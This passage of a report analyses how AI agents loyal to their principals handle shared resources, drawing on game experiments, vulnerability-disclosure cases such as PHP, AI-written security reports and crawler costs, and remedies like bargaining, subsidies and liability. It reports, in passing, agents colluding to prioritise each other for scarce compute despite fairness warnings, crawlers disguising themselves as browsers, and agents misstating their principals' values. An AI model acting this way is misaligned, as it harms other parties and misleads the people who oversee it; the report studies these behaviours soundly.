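| Public goods with a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Choosing whether to go to a bar that may be crowded | 192 | 125 |
| Trying an unknown option that may benefit all | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing numbers that must add up to a target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Hunting together, which needs everyone | 2,082 | 2,408 |

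Information lowered welfare in the first three games, where private and common interests conflict, and raised it in the next two, where those interests largely agree. The gain in the last game could be due to chance, as the agents usually cooperated there even without links.

In the public goods game, the agents would have scored about 12,830 if all of them had given and about 2,570 if none had. They therefore achieved 66% of the possible gain with no links and only 29% with every link. They tended to imitate the agents they could see, and low contributions spread. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, sellers that could see their rivals' prices were better at keeping prices high. Before making agents' actions visible, a judge should find out which behaviour other agents are likely to copy.

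As links were added in the threshold game, welfare fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to as much as 3,572 with more, and then dropped to its lowest level with all 90. Visibility can spread refusal, but it can also show agents that the group is close to its target.

With the number of links fixed at 40, welfare also depended on who could see whom. Two tight clusters joined by a single bridge produced the lowest welfare in all three games with a conflict, 13% to 33% below the best arrangement. This is the opposite of a well-known result in evolutionary game theory, where clusters protect cooperators because cooperators earn more together and others copy their success. The agents in this study saw what others did but never what they earned, so they could not copy success.

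All the agents ran the same small model, Qwen2.5 7B. The instructions for the public goods game said that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high, but didn't tell any agent to serve a particular principal. A loyal agent might free-ride from the start, leaving less cooperation that visibility could reduce.

### From a game to a deployment

An experimenter chooses a game's payoffs and usually states them in the instructions, but a firm's purchasing agent has to estimate what an upgrade is worth and may be wrong. A simulation can't reveal the true values of b and s, so a judge who has only a rough estimate should test a range of values around the point where a loyal agent should switch from declining to buying. For an upgrade that costs 3, she could test private values of 2 and 4. If the agent buys in both cases, her forecast of free-riding was wrong, but the agent is wasting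 its principal's money when the value is 2. If it declines in both, it is neglecting its own firm when the value is 4.

The wording of a game can affect behaviour as much as its payoffs do. In the 2025 experiment by Huynh and colleagues, contributions fell faster and ended lower when the instructions were in Vietnamese than in English. Real tasks also seldom look like textbook games. A judge should therefore describe the choice in the terms the deployed agent will meet, such as invoices and security alerts, and check that the result holds when the wording changes.

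Some tests come closer to real work. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 15 kinds of failure among agents that share resources or pass work to each other. In one simulation, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time. Two of them could end up giving each other priority while the rest waited, though nobody had told them to cooperate. Warnings to behave fairly often failed to prevent such behaviour.

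Most of these experiments used small, cheap models because simulating large groups takes many model calls. Firms may well choose such models for routine tasks, but the results may not hold for the strongest models. The agents also had few of the options that firms have outside a game, such as signing contracts, taking their business elsewhere or complaining to a regulator.

Finally, the welfare figures count only the players, so the results need a separate line for anyone else on the judge's list of affected people.

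## Compare the forecast with what deployed agents have done

Companies and volunteers have now used AI on shared software, public websites and real negotiations for long enough to see who gained and who lost. Few of these cases test loyal agents alone. Some of the tools take instructions step by step, and some users set out to help the public. Someone judging a forecast can still use these cases to check whether its conditions hold outside a simulation.

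### Flaws found and fixed for everyone

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software before attackers do. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic committed about $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The partners use the model for their own defence, so the benefit to others who run the same software is partly a by-product.

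Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's figures for open-source software as of 22 May. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of repairs for 97, or 6%. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repairs, or 0.8% of all findings. That implies about 26,000 findings, and about nine in ten had not yet reached the software's maintainers. Some of those may be false alarms, and maintainers may have made repairs that nobody recorded. Even so, a forecast should count repairs that users can install, because the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer users are.

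PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, got further. In 2024 a developer repairing something else noticed signs of a memory fault, but nobody knew how to attack it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking compatibility with other software. The security team decided by consensus and had few people with the necessary knowledge, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

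On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and Google's security team Wiz did so on 24 August. PHP released repairs for this flaw and a related one on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Different parties paid for each step:

| Step | Who did the work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Audit in 2024 | Quarkslab, a security firm | Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body |
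| Audit in 2026 | Calif, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| Repair | PHP's maintainers | The PHP Foundation's sponsors, and volunteers with their time |
| Installation | Web hosts and site owners | Web hosts and site owners |

The result was good partly because one sound repair was enough for all users, as with other best-shot goods, and partly because one company had reason to pay for the search. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. That is valuable publicity for a company that sells AI, so the audit may have been worth its cost to OpenAI even without the benefit to everyone else. This is an inference from OpenAI's business, since the value of the publicity is unknown.

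Calif's tools also served a principal that wanted PHP to be safer for everyone. An agent protecting one shop's website would have had much less reason to audit the whole language. The case therefore supports forecasting public benefit when the principal is a large sponsor, but it is weak evidence about ordinary users' agents.

### When news of a flaw arrives before the repair

The companies working on PHP kept its flaws secret while they prepared protections, because an unrepaired flaw is most dangerous once attackers know about it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordination among maintainers, researchers and security providers. News of the flaws began to leak on 20 October, when their identification numbers circulated online. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the EU's cyber agency advised organisations to take systems offline, so some websites became unavailable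 before the repair was ready.

Some attackers started even earlier. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the release. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The second explanation is plausible because Calif used only generally available models, though it also credited its knowledge of PHP's history. By 30 October the expected mass break-ins had not happened, but many servers were still unpatched.

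Warning more organisations early about a flaw protects more websites but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation that knows has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of a leak is 10% when 20 organisations know and 39% when 100 do. A loyal agent might warn its principal's suppliers as well, because its principal depends on them, but it would not count the added risk to strangers.

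After the release, private and common interests are much closer. Anyone can read about the flaw, so a site owner who delays is in immediate danger, and an agent maintaining the site has a strong reason to install the fix. Whittaker attributes the slow progress to PHP being widely scattered and deeply embedded, so agents could help a great deal just by knowing which software their principals run.

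### More reports for the same few readers

AI has also made it easy to send maintainers reports that don't help them. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and 14 October and closed 106 reports that described no vulnerability, duplicated another report or didn't reproduce. Daubois doesn't give the share written with AI, so we can't assume that all 106 were. But ruling out a false report written by a model takes as long as confirming a real flaw.

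The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, had a similar problem. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's security submissions were worthless AI output and only about 5% had identified a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

An example with invented numbers shows why making reports easy to write can both help and harm. Suppose reporting a real flaw earns the reporter 1,000 and is worth 3,000 to users in total, and maintainers spend 100 checking each report. The reward only moves money from one party to another, so it doesn't affect the total benefit.

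| Cost of writing a report | The reporter sends it if the chance that it is genuine exceeds | It is worth sending for everyone if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 200, by hand | 20% | 10% |
| 5, with AI | 0.5% | 3.5% |

When people write by hand, they send too few reports. With AI, they also send reports with a 3.5% to 20% chance of being genuine, and everyone gains from these on average. Reports with a 0.5% to 3.5% chance cause the harm, but a reporter's loyal agent sends them too because the maintainers have to check them. Better models may reduce false reports, as seems to have happened with Linux, but maintainers still have to deal with correct reports and duplicates.

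AI tools can also help with the checking. PHP's team uses a restricted OpenAI service to test claimed attacks and group reports that share a cause, though a person still makes every decision. OpenAI provides access as part of its support for open-source maintainers, so a company can sell tools that increase the number of reports and also provide free tools that help people read them.

Proposed changes to PHP's code nearly doubled in a year, and the number of people working on it has not kept pace (EconoTimes, *PHP Proposals Nearly Double as Contributor Growth Falls Behind*, 2026). The PHP Foundation has one full-time staff member, according to its director (The Express Tribune, *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, 2026), and 14 contractors, most of them part-time (EconoTimes). Whittaker points out that large technology companies do not pay for their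 share of PHP's use. The model of private donations predicts this, because one company's gift displaces another's.

### Crawlers that shift their costs to the host

AI crawlers download web pages for AI companies, to train models or answer users' questions. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025), Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, reported spending between 20% and 100% of each working week defending the site from crawlers. The site had dozens of short outages a week. The crawlers requested pages that take a lot of computing to produce, such as the full history of every file.

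Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of files in a month, which cost the site more than $5,000. These accounts come from the operators themselves and don't measure the burden on the web as a whole, but the bills and outages they describe have already happened.

Server capacity is a common resource. A crawler's owner gets the data, and the host pays to deliver it. Suppose a second copy of a page is worth 0.001 to the owner because it might contain a small update. If requesting it costs the owner 0.0001 and the host 0.01, a loyal crawler requests it even though the combined cost is about ten times the benefit. The owner also has little reason to fix a fault that makes the crawler download the same page repeatedly, as long as others pay for the waste.

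### When private answers replace public ones

When someone asks a programming question on a public site, the answer also helps people who have the same problem later. If she asks an AI assistant instead, she can get an answer without leaving one for others. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measures this effect by comparing the programming site Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful.

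Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower than expected from activity on comparison sites. The decline was similar among experienced and inexperienced users, so the loss wasn't limited to beginners' questions. This doesn't establish that people were worse off overall, because those who got quicker answers benefited and the study can't measure the value of the public answers that nobody wrote.

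When people leave the site, the loss falls on later readers, including any AI company that needs new public answers to train its models. This isn't free-riding in the usual sense, because the people who left may no longer use the site. Before launch, a judge should look for joint products like this one, which have a private and a public part, and ask whether an agent will separate the two.

Open-source software may face the same separation. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI tool writes it, often by assembling free software. In the model, the tool makes that software easier to use but reduces maintainers' direct contact with users. Maintainers earn a return through that contact, so fewer of them find it worthwhile to contribute.

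Suppose a maintainer spends 6,000 a year on a free library with 10,000 users. All of them read its documentation, and 2% of readers buy a support plan for 50, which brings in 10,000. If AI tools double the number of users but only a fifth of them read the documentation, income falls to 4,000. The maintainer then stops work on the library, even if it is worth 5 to each of its 20,000 users, or 100,000 in total. Each user's agent chose a good library but had no reason to visit the documentation that led to support sales.

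These figures are invented, and the paper's result is a prediction from a model, not a count of abandoned projects. The prediction depends on how maintainers earn their living. A company that pays someone to maintain a library for its own products doesn't need visitors, so AI tools would not remove its reason to keep funding the work.

One business has reported a pattern like the one in the model. In January 2026 Adam Wathan, who created Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages, said that the toolkit was more popular than ever, but that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. He blamed AI. One company's figures can't rule out other causes, but they show why to track both use, which rose, and the activity that paid for upkeep, which fell.

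### When people let an AI act for them

Experiments can show what the same people would have done without AI, which field cases rarely do. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people bargain in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips whose values differed from player to player, and nobody knew the others' values. In one game each player could use an adviser that recommended moves, in another a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and in a third a delegate that made moves without needing approval. The same model powered all three, and players could ignore it on any turn.

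| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players who preferred it | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's gains, as a share of the most it could earn | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Average gain to both traders from an accepted offer made without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% of players preferred no AI. The second row compares the groups with people in an earlier study, who achieved 53.7% of the possible gains without AI. Only the delegate made a noticeable difference. Its p-value was 0.033, but rose to 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons, so the evidence that delegation helped is only suggestive.

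They attribute the difference to players who weakened the AI's proposals. Nearly a third of players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it before sending, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. About 70% of players who received the coach's advice kept their original offer. But the test also put the adviser and coach at a disadvantage, because players had 60 seconds to make a proposal and the model used more than ten of them, which left less time to read its advice.

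Players who made no proposals with AI seemed to benefit from other people's delegates. In delegate games they earned 21.6% more than people in the earlier study, and slightly more than the players who did use the delegate. But the gain wasn't statistically significant either. Zhu and colleagues note that the adviser's offers were about as good as the delegate's and about as numerous among accepted trades, yet non-users in the adviser games gained nothing. So the gain in delegate games is probably due in part to self-selection, since better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves.

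The rules of the game also favoured a good result. Every trade needed both sides to agree, so an agent could serve its principal only by offering something another player wanted. A crawler doesn't need such agreement from the site it visits. Loyal agents are likely to treat others better when those others can refuse, although a trade between two parties can still hurt a third.

Delegation can make people more cooperative in social dilemmas. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment by Domingos and colleagues using a game of collective risk, in which a group loses its savings if it doesn't contribute enough. Groups whose members delegated their choices to simple programs cooperated more and reached the target more often. One explanation is that people who choose a program in advance can't abandon the plan in anger when someone else gives less. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human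 cooperation when acting through autonomous machines*, also found that people cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car beforehand than when they decided on the spot. They attribute this to people thinking less about the immediate reward when programming the car.

Delegation can have the opposite effect when it lets people avoid asking openly for something wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but no more than 16% were honest when they set a machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. The experiment tested cheating rather than contributions to a public good, but the payer lost what the cheats gained.

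How a principal instructs an agent may therefore matter as much as the decision to delegate. Writing "contribute 2 units each round" forces her to think about her share, while moving a slider towards "profit" lets her leave the unpleasant details to the machine. The programs in the cooperation studies followed fixed rules, so those results may not carry over to a language-model agent that decides for itself how to reach a goal.

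### What to monitor after launch

A judge needs figures from before the launch, because a shared service may already be losing contributors or running out of money. Four kinds of change matter most:

| What to track | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Useful repairs, answers and payments, and how many parties provide them | Use grows but contributions don't |
| Load on shared services | Requests, staff hours and bills | Each useful result costs more |
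| People without agents | Prices, waiting times and success rates | They do worse where agents are common |
| Who pays | Each party's share of the upkeep | Costs move to volunteers or to one sponsor |

Activity alone is a poor measure of contributions. Suppose a project used to receive 100 security reports a month, of which 20 were real, and now receives 300, of which 30 are real. The number of real flaws found has risen by half. But if each report takes three hours to check, the checking time per real flaw has doubled from 15 hours to 30. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a repair is worth and whether the maintainers have another 600 hours a month to spend on checking.

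Figures for server load should separate agents from people where possible. Crawlers can disguise themselves as ordinary browsers, so a developer that runs agents should publish how to recognise them and keep its own record of their requests. It can then compare the costs its agents impose on hosts with the value its users receive, without waiting for a host to complain.

Effects on people without agents are the hardest to assess, because those who decline an agent may differ from those who accept one. A developer could launch early in randomly chosen towns and, within those towns, randomly select some people who won't get access yet. Comparing these people with residents of towns where nobody has access would show how other people's agents affect them, without the self-selection that makes the negotiation study hard to interpret. User satisfaction can't replace this comparison. Zhu and colleagues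 likewise recommend evaluating whole groups, because groups didn't earn the most with the assistant people liked best.

Finally, a service can appear to work well while its funding becomes less secure. Barron (2026) explains in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that when AI tools brought PHP a very large number of reports and code changes, the foundation used a grant to hire extra help for a short period. The record of who pays should therefore include when each grant, free service or volunteer commitment ends, and what the work would cost the remaining parties if nobody renewed that support.

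## Choose rules, payments or bargaining that close the gap

Loyal agents will do what is best for everyone if it also serves their principals, so closing the gap doesn't require making them less loyal. In the second variant of the 100-firm example, each agent turns down an upgrade that costs 3 a month because it is worth only 2 to its own firm, although each of the other 99 would gain 0.1. The agent would buy the upgrade under any arrangement that improved its firm's payoff from upgrading, relative to not upgrading, by more than 1.

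### Let the agents strike a deal

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that the parties could arrange this themselves if bargaining cost nothing, and that the land would go to its more valuable use whether or not the law made one party pay for damage to the other. In his example, a rancher's third steer destroys $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the steer would earn the rancher $2 and the law makes him pay for the damage, he won't keep it. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to give it up, and both gain. If the steer would earn $4, the rancher keeps it under either law, and the law determines only whether he pays the farmer for the crops.

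The firms' agents could make a similar deal. Suppose each of the 99 neighbours' agents offers 0.02 a month if the remaining firm upgrades. That firm pays 3 for an upgrade worth 2 to it and receives 1.98 from its neighbours, so it gains 0.98. Each neighbour gains 0.08 after its payment. Together the firms are 8.9 better off, with every agent acting only for its own principal.

Coase knew that real bargaining is costly, because someone has to find the other parties, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. In the firms' deal, a cost of 0.09 per neighbour would use up the whole gain, and a manager's time could easily cost more than that.

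Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents can remove most of this cost. An agent that knows its principal well could find the other parties, state exact terms and settle in a split second. In one of Krier's examples, a family whose child has asthma has an agent that quotes delivery trucks a fee for bringing diesel fumes into the street. A truck's agent either pays or takes another route. The agents waive the fee for a neighbour in labour who needs to reach hospital. A ban would treat the delivery and the hospital trip alike, and a planner would have to know every household's circumstances to do better.

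The argument is strongest when a harm is spread thinly over many people. Today, 10,000 residents who each lose a little from a factory's emissions rarely organise, so the factory can ignore them. Their agents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. If bargaining costs each neighbour's agent 0.001 instead of 0.09, the firms keep almost all of the 8.9.

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK research agency ARIA, likewise expects AI to make it far easier to find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements. Shahidi and colleagues add that when agents make it easier to learn people's preferences, verify identities and enforce contracts, markets can use designs that used to be impractical. Krier's proposal keeps the state. Courts would still enforce agreements, elected governments would decide who starts with which rights, and the law would forbid catastrophic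 acts, such as releasing a pathogen, instead of putting a price on them.

### Who stays out of the deal

Making bargaining easier doesn't give every agent a reason to take part. If all 100 firms agree to upgrade, each gains 8.9 a month. But if the agreement takes effect only when every firm signs, the last one can hold out for a large share of the 881 a month that the other 99 stand to gain together. If the agreement can go ahead without everyone, a firm that stays out gains 9.9 a month from the others' upgrades and pays nothing.

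Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, model this as a choice by each party whether to join, followed by bargaining among those who do. Suppose the firms that join form a club, which buys upgrades for its members whenever they benefit as a group. Like the parent company that owned 12 of the firms, the club benefits from upgrades only if it has at least 12 members. In a club of 13 or more, any member can leave and the rest will still upgrade. The largest stable club therefore has 12 members, each of which gains 0.1, and the firms get only 12% of the possible benefit.

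Even that club breaks up if joining costs more than 0.1 a month. Dixit and Olson's model has equilibria that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs rule out the efficient one. So it matters whether agents eliminate transaction costs or only reduce them. Hong and Lim (2016) tested the theory on people and found that bargaining fell short of full efficiency, though by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in larger groups.

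The club would do much better if it could also pay outsiders to upgrade. An outside upgrade is worth 0.1 to each member, so 11 members together gain 1.1 from it and can afford the payment of slightly more than 1 that the outsider needs. If they paid the other 89 firms to upgrade, they would produce 89% of the possible benefit. Each of the 11 has a reason to stay, because ten members would gain only 1 from an outside upgrade, which is less than the payment. But every firm would prefer to be among the 89, who gain 8.8 each while the payers gain 0.8 each.

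Saijo and Yamato (2001), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, show that a person can gain by staying out of even a well-designed scheme. In their example, two people each have 10 units to divide between private use x and a public good y, and each values the result at x^0.6 × y^0.4. If both join an efficient scheme, each keeps 6 units and together they provide 8 units of the public good, an outcome each values at 6.73. If one stays out, the other keeps 6 and provides 4 alone. The person who stayed out keeps all 10 units and still benefits from the public good, which gives that person a value of 6.93 and the other 5.10.

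They prove that, under mild conditions, no scheme for two people can guarantee that both want to join when neither can exclude the other from the benefit. A similar result holds for larger groups when the scheme aims at an efficient outcome. Better agents can't solve this problem, because staying out is better for the principal. Someone has to make joining compulsory or tie it to a benefit that outsiders can be denied.

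### Hidden values and unequal agents

To reach a bargain, the parties also have to reveal roughly what it is worth to them. Suppose a shared filter costs 1 per firm, and each firm has a 90% chance of valuing it at 3 and a 10% chance of valuing it at 0.9. The average value is 2.79, so a large group should almost certainly buy it. But if every firm has to agree to pay 1, a single firm that values the filter at 0.9 will refuse and block the purchase. The chance that every firm agrees is 81% with two firms, 35% with ten and almost zero with 100.

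The group could charge low-value firms less, but a high-value firm's agent can then claim that its firm's value is low. With two firms, that claim might stop the deal. With 100, one more low claim hardly matters, so every agent has reason to make it, and the group collects 0.9 per firm for a filter that costs 1 per firm. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove more generally that when everyone has to agree and values are private and independent, the chance of an efficient agreement falls towards zero as the group grows. Training agents not to leak facts that weaken their principals' position, which is one definition of loyalty, could make this worse.

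Krier anticipates that people will name absurd prices. If a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner could privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine the entries into one offer that pays everyone the same price. A homeowner who overstated would risk the deal without raising their own payment. This works less well if every homeowner has to agree, because the common price can't be lower than the highest entry. Suppose 100 homeowners would accept 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Their losses add up to 5,050, but a common price of 100 costs the developer 10,000, so a project worth 7,000 fails even though it is worth more than the losses. The owner with the highest entry can also still raise everyone's payment. Krier also suggests taxing people on the values they claim. At an invented rate of 1% a year, a homeowner who demanded $10 million would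 owe $100,000 annually. The tax discourages bluffing but also penalises someone who really does value her home that highly.

Agents may also differ in skill. In the firms' deal, where the neighbours could pay the upgrading firm anything from 1 to 9.9, a stronger agent could move the payment in its principal's favour without changing the total benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that participants in Project Deal with weaker agents did not know they were losing out. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models bargained better in simulated consumer sales, and that the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's.

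In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a model's capability mainly affected how much value a deal created. Which company made the model had more influence on how the parties divided that value. A model's results when bargaining with a copy of itself didn't carry over to bargaining with other companies' models, so a judge should test the pairs of models that will actually meet.

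Inequality between agents reduces the total benefit when it prevents agreement. Huang and colleagues gave one negotiating agent more information than the other. In one setting, a moderate advantage cut the agreement rate to nearly zero. However, they ran each setting only three times, and larger advantages didn't consistently have larger effects. To protect people who can't afford a good agent, Krier proposes vouchers or free basic agents, much as states provide public defenders.

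Finally, the neighbours need to know that the firm has installed the upgrade and keeps it running. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until software confirms that the firm has done its part. Software can check which version a firm is running more easily than whether the firm keeps a promise to read security alerts carefully.

### Subsidies and fees

A subsidy avoids the need for unanimous agreement if the payer can raise the money by compulsion. In the second variant, the smallest subsidy that changes the decision is just over 1 a month per firm, or about 100 in total. The upgrades cost 300 and produce 1,190 in benefits, for a net gain of 890. The subsidy is a transfer, so it doesn't reduce that gain. If a levy of 1 per firm funds it, each firm still ends up 8.9 better off.

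The smallest subsidy works only if the payer knows what the upgrade is worth to each buyer. A payer could instead offer the amount that everyone else gains from the upgrade. Each agent would then compare the upgrade's value to its firm plus that amount with the cost, just as someone who cared about all 100 firms would.

| Value to buyer | Value to each other firm | No subsidy | Subsidy of just over 1 | Subsidy equal to the others' gain | Best for all 100 |
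|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | buys | buys | buys | buy |
| 2 | 0.1 | declines | buys | buys | buy |
| 1 | 0.1 | declines | declines | buys | buy |
| 2 | 0.005 | declines | buys | declines | decline |

The larger subsidy leads to the right decision in every row, and the payer needs to know only how the upgrade affects others, not what it is worth to its buyer. But when each other firm gains 0.1, the larger subsidy costs 9.9 per firm instead of 1, and much of that goes to firms that would have bought the upgrade anyway. The smaller subsidy pays the firm in the first row unnecessarily, fails to persuade the firm in the third and causes a wasteful purchase in the last. If the upgrade diverts attacks to neighbours, even a small subsidy does harm.

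A payer can also learn how much to pay by trial and error. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proposes a two-phase method. The payer, such as an insurer that offers discounts, first estimates which payments change the agent's choices, then uses those payments to steer it. If the agent learns reasonably well and explores enough, the average shortfall from the best outcome shrinks towards zero over time. But a loyal agent that understands the scheme may refuse a low offer to get a higher one. If it refuses 1.1 for three months, it gives up 0.3, and it recovers that loss in the first month if the payer then raises the offer to 2.

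A fee of just over 1 for firms that don't upgrade would change their decision as the subsidy does, but the firms would bear the cost. Fees suit cases where an action causes the harm. In the crawler example, a second copy of a page was worth 0.001 to the crawler's owner and cost the host 0.01 to deliver. A fee of 0.01 per request would stop such downloads but still allow any that are worth more than they cost. A fee on messages could ease congestion similarly. But the host can only charge crawlers it recognises, so a loyal crawler gains by posing as an ordinary browser.

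### Liability and conditions of access

Liability makes the party that causes harm pay the victims, so nobody has to set a price in advance. Under this rule, a firm that doesn't upgrade would owe the other 99 an average of 9.9 a month, so its agent buys the upgrade. But victims have to trace the harm to its source. If they succeed only 10% of the time, the expected bill falls to 0.99. The upgrade is then worth 2.99 to the firm but costs 3, so its agent doesn't buy it.

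Coase's example of a railway shows why full compensation can also cause trouble. Sparks from its engines set fire to crops beside the track.

| Trains a day | Value of the service | Running cost | Crops burned | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $50 | $60 | $40 |
| 2 | $250 | $100 | $120 | $30 |

A railway that must pay for the crops its trains burn runs one train instead of two, which is better. But a farmer who receives full compensation doesn't care whether his crops burn or reach the market, so he plants closer to the track. More crops burn, and the advantage of making the railway liable shrinks or disappears.

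A firm that is sure to be compensated for harm may stop screening the messages it receives. Suppose the victim could prevent a loss of 10 with a filter that costs 2, while the source would have to spend 6 to prevent it. If the source is liable and the two can't bargain, the source spends 6 to do what the victim could have done for 2. So when bargaining is difficult, liability works best if it falls on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Compensating victims only if they took sensible precautions also helps.

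Anyone who controls access to something valuable can make the upgrade a condition of access. A marketplace, for example, can require it from every firm whose agent trades there. If access is worth more than 1 a month to a firm, its agent upgrades without a subsidy. The marketplace can exclude a free rider from trading, even though neighbours can't exclude it from a safer network. To enforce the rule, the operator needs to check only whether each firm has the upgrade. Before imposing it, the operator should establish that the upgrade is worth requiring, because in the last row of the subsidy table the same rule would waste money at every firm.

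### Repeated dealing and sanctions

Like the two cars that take turns, the 100 firms could each keep upgrading as long as all the others do. A firm that drops out then gains 9.9 for one month and nothing afterwards, instead of 8.9 every month. Its agent will therefore keep upgrading if it gives next month's payoff just over 10% of the weight it gives this month's, or more.

Mistakes are a bigger problem than impatience. If each firm has a 1% chance of missing an upgrade by accident in any month, at least one of the 100 will miss one in 63% of months, and the arrangement will soon collapse. Large groups need a penalty that falls only on the firm at fault. But if a firm has to pay to punish another, it would rather let its neighbours do it, so sanctions are also a public good. Giving agents the power to punish isn't enough. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that some models contributed little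 even when they had that power.

Agents might also write the rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) placed five agents at a shared fishery and let them propose laws as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted, and the winning laws applied automatically in later rounds. When there were enough fish for everyone, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.21 after correction for multiple tests.

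When the fishery couldn't feed all five agents, lawmaking gave no clear benefit. The agents drafted laws that would have removed one member to save the rest, but usually voted them down. In a replay of one such law, agents voted for it 8% of the time when a preview showed which agent would be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the preview showed no victim. Starting the group with a shared reserve raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, almost always without removing anyone. A group of loyal agents is therefore more likely to adopt a rule that harms some members if it can compensate them. A vote for such a rule may only mean that the agents hadn't worked out who would be harmed.

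### CoopEval: reputation, mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these remedies in four social dilemmas with two or three players, including a public goods game. They instructed agents built on six models to maximise their own points. The models played in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the remedies work. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

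- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with 80% probability. If defection ends cooperation for good, cooperating is worth 10 in total and defecting is worth 7.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each player sees what its new partner did in recent rounds. In one version, it also sees how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players may hand their choice to a mediator. A suitable one cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does, so delegating is never worse than defecting.
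- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2, it ends up with 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator ends up with 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the results below, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results of a simulation where users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

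| Remedy | Share of the possible gain, all six models equally common | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a remedy, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost all the time. When a remedy was added, agents given the same instruction to maximise points cooperated substantially, and they mostly justified it by their own interest. Competition between models also favoured cooperation, because the remedies made cooperation profitable and so the successful agents were cooperative ones. In the experiments of Willis and colleagues, by contrast, copying successful users destroyed cooperation in large groups.

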